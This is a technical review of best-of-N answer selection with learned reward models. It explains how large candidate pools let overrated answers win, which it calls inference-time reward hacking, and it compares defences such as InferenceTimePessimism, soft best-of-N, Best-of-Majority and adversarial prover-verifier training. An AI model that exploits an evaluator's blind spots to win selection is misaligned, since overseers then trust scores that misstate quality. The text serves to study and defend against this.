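When the changes are made one at a time, one improves the result and two lower it by less than 0.08 each. Adding these effects gives an expected quality of 0.678 for the combined run, but the actual quality is 0.071, because a larger pool multiplies the chance of drawing c, which the other two changes have already raised. The last column shows that every change would have helped with a perfect evaluator, so the pools improved and the drop in quality came from the ranking.

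Real evaluators will rarely fail this badly, and detecting smaller effects takes more labels. With 300 prompts, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points, so a developer who cares about a loss of two points needs several thousand prompts. If the budget covers only one run besides the baseline, that run should change both the sampler and N, using the largest N that users will encounter. Runs that change only one of the two can wait until the combined run shows a loss that needs explaining.

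The runs will also reveal answers that the evaluator overrates, which make excellent training data. Once a developer has used these answers to repair the evaluator, they can no longer be used to test it. All of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require the procedure under test to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels that will certify it.

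## What can be done to make selection withstand the change?

When a test shows that an evaluator loses accuracy under new settings, the developer can select more cautiously, retrain the evaluator, or go back to the old settings. A more cautious selection rule is usually the easiest to try because it leaves the generator and the evaluator unchanged.

### A penalty for large changes in probability

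In best-of-N, the number of candidates controls both how widely the system searches and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second setting, β, for caution. Let p be the sampler that supplies the candidates. The method aims for the distribution π with the highest expected score after subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence,

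½ · E_p[(π(y)/p(y) − 1)²].

Because the penalty is squared, making a rare answer 100 times as likely costs about 120 times as much as making it ten times as likely. The best distribution under this penalty is

π(y) = p(y) · max(s(y) − λ, 0)/β,

where the normalising constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores below λ has no chance of selection. Above λ, selection multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds λ.

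Computing λ exactly requires summing over every possible answer, so the method estimates it from N draws by finding the value that the scores exceed by β on average, counting any score below that value as an excess of zero. It then samples from π by rejection sampling. If the highest possible score is 1, it goes through another N draws, accepts each with probability max(s(y) − λ, 0)/(1 − λ), and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one extra draw.

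In the three-answer example, the sampler produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and the evaluator overrates the worthless c. With β = 0.0173 and a large pool, λ is about 0.743. The method never accepts a, accepts b 22% of the time when it is drawn, and always accepts c. It needs about 15 draws on average and returns c 1.5% of the time, for an expected quality of 0.788. Generating more candidates doesn't change that expected quality, whereas with best-of-N it falls to 0.294 at a thousand candidates.

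The main theorem, Theorem 4.1, compares the method with any policy one would like to match. As before, ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on the sampler's answers and C measures how well the sampler covers the policy's answers. Once N exceeds roughly 1/β, up to a logarithmic factor, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

The middle term is the regret from being too cautious, and the last is the regret from trusting the scores too much. Setting β = √(ε²/C) makes all three terms equal, so the regret is proportional to √(C · ε²), the lowest that any method can guarantee. The example uses this formula to set β.

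The guarantee holds for every larger N, so accuracy can decline as N grows but can't fall below the guaranteed level.

This protection requires more draws. If ε is 0.001, the method needs about 1,000 draws, compared with 100 for best-of-N at its best setting, ignoring constant factors. A developer also has to choose β without knowing ε² or C. In the experiments with Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, the method with the best β turned a 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain with the weakest reward model, but did no better than best-of-N with the two strongest.

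### Choosing at random among the high scores

Soft best-of-N is a simpler method that draws N candidates and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(κ · s(y)). At κ = 0 it picks a candidate at random, and as κ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. With a very large pool, its answers follow a distribution proportional to p(y) · exp(κ · s(y)), which gives the highest expected score for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sampler. That divergence penalises large density ratios less severely than the chi-squared penalty does. In the three-answer example with a very large pool, soft best-of-N's expected quality peaks at 0.756, at κ of about 12, compared with 0.796 for InferenceTimePessimism at its best β.

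*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which approximates the same distribution with a single setting, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result is within 0.007 of the ideal distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Replacing scores with percentiles roughly ensures this even spread. But randomising the number of candidates doesn't prevent a decline. With an average of 1,000 candidates, the three-answer example again gives 0.294.

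The protection has to come from choosing the setting well, which Khalaf and colleagues call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the setting at which a slight increase in that setting no longer changes expected true quality. For soft best-of-N, this happens when proxy percentile and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected answers. The developer has to collect the true scores only once, and the algorithm runs without access to the generator.

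HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true quality either moves in one direction as the setting increases or reverses exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but that is too general. Evaluator B from the earlier comparison, whose accuracy drops in the top 0.1% of its scores, is a counterexample if 90% of the answers in its top 0.001% are correct. Best-of-N is then right 33% of the time with one candidate, 58% with 50, 24% with 5,000 and 90% with a million. For best-of-N, the theorem does hold if true quality reverses direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Otherwise, HedgeTune may stop at the wrong turning point, so plotting the whole measured curve is safer.

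Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen κ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Some of these small models always disagreed with the larger one, and for these the best κ was 0, which ignores the scores.

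Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study when this randomness helps. They assume that both proxy and true scores are percentiles under the sampler. Their bound on the regret of soft best-of-N uses a "tilted" error,

(1/κ) · log E_p[exp(κ · e(y))],

where e(y) is the squared error on answer y. This is close to the mean squared error when κ is small, and approaches the largest squared error on any answer as κ grows. Their bound for best-of-N uses the largest error, which soft best-of-N avoids. But soft best-of-N adds a term proportional to 1/κ, because it sometimes passes over the best answer. Smoothing therefore gives the better bound when the largest error is much bigger than the typical one, and the worse bound when the evaluator makes no errors.

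For the raw scores in the three-answer example, the mean squared error is only 0.001, but the tilted error is 0.03 at κ = 5 and 0.31 at κ = 10. The bound gives no information here because it exceeds 1 at every κ, and regret can never exceed 1. It multiplies the error by a factor that grows as the evaluator's highest-scoring answer becomes rarer, and this factor is enormous for page-long answers.

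Experiments support the qualitative claim. Aminian and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per prompt, using prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and treated a language-model judge's scores as the true ones. With a weak reward model, best-of-N performed worse when the pool was large, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline.

### Discarding rare or unfamiliar answers

The rules so far limit how far selection can raise an answer's probability, but a developer can also remove suspicious candidates before comparing scores. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems with one correct final answer. The method groups the N candidates by final answer and discards any group whose share of the pool falls below a cut-off. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. It can also return the top k answers, in which case it succeeds if any of them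 is right.

If the correct answer has probability p*, the theory sets the cut-off at three quarters of p*. For a single returned answer, the regret is then at most the evaluator's error on the correct answer, plus a constant times √(ε²/p*), plus a term that shrinks exponentially as N grows. Adding candidates only makes the measured shares more accurate, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

If b is the correct answer in the three-answer example, the cut-off is 0.224. In a large pool, the cut-off removes c and keeps a and b, so the method returns b and reaches the maximum quality of 0.8. In a pool of four, a single c has a share of 0.25, so it is kept.

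However, the method can't return a correct answer rarer than the cut-off. On the harder prompt described earlier, b has a probability of only 0.01, so a cut-off of 0.224 would almost always discard it. A developer rarely knows p* and has to use one cut-off for many problems. The method also needs answers that can be grouped, so it suits numerical answers much better than essays.

Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on 500 problems from MATH, with 500 candidates for each problem. Best-of-N scored 83.6%, majority voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cut-off. Best-of-Majority clearly improved on best-of-N, but its largest advantage over voting was one percentage point, or five problems. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it did better than both from 200 candidates onwards and didn't decline much up to 2,000, whereas best-of-N tended to get worse.

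The cut-off exists because the evaluator's training data probably contained few examples of answers that the generator rarely gives. That inference is reasonable only if the data came from a similar sampler.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity without counting answers. They train a small "predictor" network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the generator. The predictor tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score and select the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training the predictor requires no correctness labels, and using it takes about as much compute as scoring each candidate a second time.

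They trained the predictor on a Llama model's answers to GSM8K training problems, then used the OASST reward model to select from N answers, with N up to 512. The table gives each method's highest accuracy at any N, followed by its accuracy at N = 512.

| Test problems | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
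| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the best result of ordinary best-of-N and lost only 1.5 points by 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whereas their method measures how unusual each answer is to the reward model. A predictor trained to match a random network instead of the reward model helped much less. A larger predictor fit the activations better but did worse, probably because it reproduced unusual answers too well to flag them.

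On the other two sets, the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, did best, so adding the reward model's scores made selection worse. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from enforcing a format. In one example that Yu and colleagues examine, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that did not follow the requested format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A penalty that mainly enforces a format would help less on tasks with no fixed format.

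They also prove that the penalty beats best-of-N by a margin that grows with N, but only in a simplified linear model under assumptions they describe as fairly strong.

### Combining the generator with several evaluators

The generator's own probabilities and a second evaluator could both help expose an overrated answer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines them in a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". For each candidate, the method computes a weighted sum of the generator's log-probability and the other models' scores. It then picks a candidate by soft best-of-N, after correcting for the fact that the candidates came from the generator.

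With one generator and one evaluator, the target distribution is proportional to p(y)^t · exp(κ · s(y)). The exponent t acts like an inverse temperature on whole answers. Setting t = 1 gives ordinary soft best-of-N, and larger values favour answers that are more probable under the generator. In the three-answer example with κ = 20 and a very large pool, raising t from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of returning c from 15% to 0.06% and raises the expected quality from 0.676 to 0.796. But longer answers have lower probabilities, so a high t can favour answers that are too short, as happens in machine translation.

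Wang and colleagues fit the weights to a small set of candidates with true scores. Their algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the expected true quality of the selected candidates. A weight can become negative if a model tends to give worse candidates higher scores. As the pool grows, the gap between the actual and target distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it can remain large even for big pools if the target favours answers the generator rarely produces.

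Adding evaluators helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues calculate the effect for questions with two possible answers and m equally reliable evaluators with normally distributed errors. If each evaluator alone is right 84% of the time, four with independent errors are right 98% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, four are right 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise that above about 92%. Evaluators trained on answers from the same sampler are likely to share its gaps. If c was missing from all their training data, they may all overrate it. BayesianPRM lowers scores when its scorers disagree, so it can also miss errors they share.

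### Why caution about N doesn't repair a change of sampler

Most of these rules keep the selected answers close to the sampler that supplies the candidates. Let q be this test sampler, p the training sampler and r the distribution of the answers that a rule returns. If the rule makes no answer more than B times as likely as under q, and q makes no answer more than M times as likely as p did, then

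E_r[e] ≤ B · E_q[e] ≤ B · M · E_p[e].

For best-of-N, B is N. For InferenceTimePessimism with scores between 0 and 1, B is at most 1 + 1/β however many candidates the system draws, which is why the method withstands a large pool. But no selection rule changes M, which depends only on the two samplers. If the evaluator is already unreliable on ordinary answers from q, a rule that stays close to q still selects from answers the evaluator judges unreliably.

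The next table shows the results of applying rules tuned for the training sampler to the test sampler used earlier, which produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. In the last three rows, the pool is very large.

| Selection rule | Expected quality, training sampler | Expected quality, test sampler |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0.589 | 0.570 |
| Best-of-14 | 0.787 | 0.183 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.0173 | 0.788 | 0 |
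| Soft best-of-N, κ = 12 | 0.756 | 0.216 |
| Best-of-Majority, cut-off 0.224 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

InferenceTimePessimism fails here because c is now common enough that the method can give it all the probability without exceeding the penalty's limits. Increasing β helps only by weakening the selection, and no value of β does better than a single random draw, which scores 0.570. A perfect evaluator would reach 0.8 on the same candidates. HedgeTune would also need new true scores for outputs from q, because the best setting for one sampler can be harmful for another.

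Best-of-Majority still works because c remains below the cut-off. If the new sampler produced c a quarter of the time, the method would keep c and always return it. Yu and colleagues' predictor could fail in the same way. They train it on the generator's answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If a new generator often wrote answers like c, a predictor trained on that generator would learn to treat such answers as normal. Training the predictor on the evaluator's actual training answers would avoid this, but their experiments don't test it.

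The opinion pool could also shift selection back towards the training sampler. Giving the old sampler's log-probability a weight of 1 and the new one's a weight of 0 makes the target distribution proportional to p(y) · exp(κ · s(y)), which restores the 0.756 in the example if there are enough candidates. But for long answers, the probabilities under two models usually differ so much that one candidate would get nearly all the weight. Even if this worked, it would lose much of the benefit of a better generator.

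### Training on a mixture of samplers

The direct remedy is to train the evaluator on answers like those it will have to rank. If the training data contains equal shares of answers from J samplers, the evaluator's mean squared error on any one sampler's answers is at most J times its error on the mixture, regardless of answer length. Three generators, each sampled at four temperatures, give J = 12. In best-of-N selection from one of these samplers, the evaluator's mean squared error on the selected answer is at most 12N times its error on the mixture.

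An equal mixture of the two samplers in the table would produce c about 5% of the time. A hundred training draws from the mixture would have a 0.6% chance of missing c, compared with 90% for draws from the training sampler alone. But the developer has to divide the labels among more samplers, and the guarantee doesn't cover a sampler outside the mixture, such as next year's model.

Recent experiments give some support for mixed training. The most direct evidence is from the software-repair study by Mohsin and colleagues, where training on a wider mix of errors made the verifier better at catching errors on other issues. The prefix evaluator of Zhou and colleagues was also trained on outputs from several generators and transferred well, but no comparison isolates the effect of the mixture. Evidence for mixing temperatures is weaker, because the verifier that Piotrowski and colleagues trained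 on mixed temperatures still did worse than majority voting in larger candidate pools.

Mixing samplers doesn't solve the problem of large pools, because a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 answers will usually be missing from a few thousand training examples.

### Labelling what the evaluator selects

A developer can find such mistakes by running best-of-N with the current evaluator and labelling the winners, then add those labelled answers to the training data and refit the evaluator. In the three-answer example, three pools of 1,000 draws have a 95% chance of including c at least once. The evaluator selects c whenever it appears, so labelling the three winners is as likely to reveal the error as labelling all 3,000 answers, which would take a thousand times as many labels.

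One round may not be enough, because correcting the score of c can leave another overrated kind of answer at the top. The developer should also keep the ordinary answers in the training set, since the winners include few of the mistakes that the evaluator already rejects. Och's tuning method for machine translation similarly added each round's new translations to the old ones.

V1 and DynamicRubric, the two 2026 methods described earlier, update the evaluator as the generator changes. This helps with unfamiliar answers from a new version of the model, but may not help with the rare answers that rank first in a large pool. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the benefit of labelling these top-ranked answers. A useful experiment would retrain one evaluator on top-ranked answers and another on the same number of random answers, then compare them on new pools of hundreds or thousands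 of candidates.

### Reweighting old answers

If new labels are too expensive, the developer can weight the old training answers by their density ratios, so that on average the training loss matches the loss under the new sampler. This changes what the evaluator learns mainly when it can't fit all the answers well, because the weights then affect which answers it fits better.

The weights have the same limits in training as in testing. They can't correct the score of an answer missing from the old data, and they become very uneven for long answers. Capping the largest weights reduces the unevenness, but the loss then no longer matches the new sampler.

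Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighting holds only if the density ratios have an upper limit, and for long answers that limit is often too large to be useful. There also appears to be no experimental evidence from 2025 or 2026 that weighting preserves best-of-N accuracy after a change of temperature or generator. Weighting is better suited to small adjustments than to replacing one model with another.

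### Training against a generator that tries to mislead

In prover–verifier training, one model learns to write wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, while the evaluator learns to reject them. Some versions also train a generator to write correct answers that the evaluator can recognise. Training rewards the misleading generator for exploiting the evaluator's errors, so it may produce kinds of answer that would take millions of ordinary draws to appear.

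The aim resembles that of the trustable verifiers described earlier, which must reject every faulty solution whatever its source. But the guarantee is much weaker, because the evaluator learns only from the errors its opponent finds. A weak opponent may repeat a few tricks, while a strong one may fool the evaluator with strange texts that no normal generator would write, training it on answers it will never have to rank.

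Training also needs a way to check outputs that doesn't depend on the evaluator. An answer key can show that a mathematical solution reached the wrong result, and a good test suite can do the same for many programs. For essays, people would have to judge whether those the evaluator scored highly are actually good.

In the experiment by Mohsin and colleagues, a language model wrote subtle errors for the verifier to catch. The experiment supports training on harder mistakes, but it did not directly test how evaluators trained this way perform on very large pools of candidates. Yu and colleagues doubt that training can anticipate every way to exploit a reward model, because good answers are much easier to collect than a complete set of misleading ones. That is a good reason not to rely on this training alone, but an evaluator can still improve greatly by learning to reject the most common tricks.

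### Keeping to settings that passed a test

The simplest option, which requires no new method, is to use only the generator, temperature, truncation rule, search procedure and number of candidates that the developer has already tested together. The measured accuracy then applies as long as the prompts are similar. It stops applying once the developer replaces the generator, so the developer has to test again after every model update.

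Keeping N small sometimes loses little accuracy. The accuracy of the selectors that Brown and colleagues tested barely rose after 100 candidates, so stopping there instead of at 10,000 would have required 99% fewer candidates.

Limiting the number of candidates does the most harm on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. If one answer in 200 is correct, a pool of 16 contains a correct answer only 8% of the time, compared with 99% for a pool of 1,000. A developer with a reliable checker, such as a proof assistant, therefore has little reason to keep the pool small. With a learned evaluator, the larger pool is worthwhile only if the evaluator can recognise a rare correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones, and a test with 16 candidates can't show whether it can.

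A developer can limit costs by keeping the tested settings for ordinary requests and using a larger pool only for hard problems, where a person or a stronger checker reviews the highest-scoring answers. The developer can then use some of the labels from those reviews to help retrain the evaluator, and set others aside to test whether a larger pool is safe for more of the prompts.
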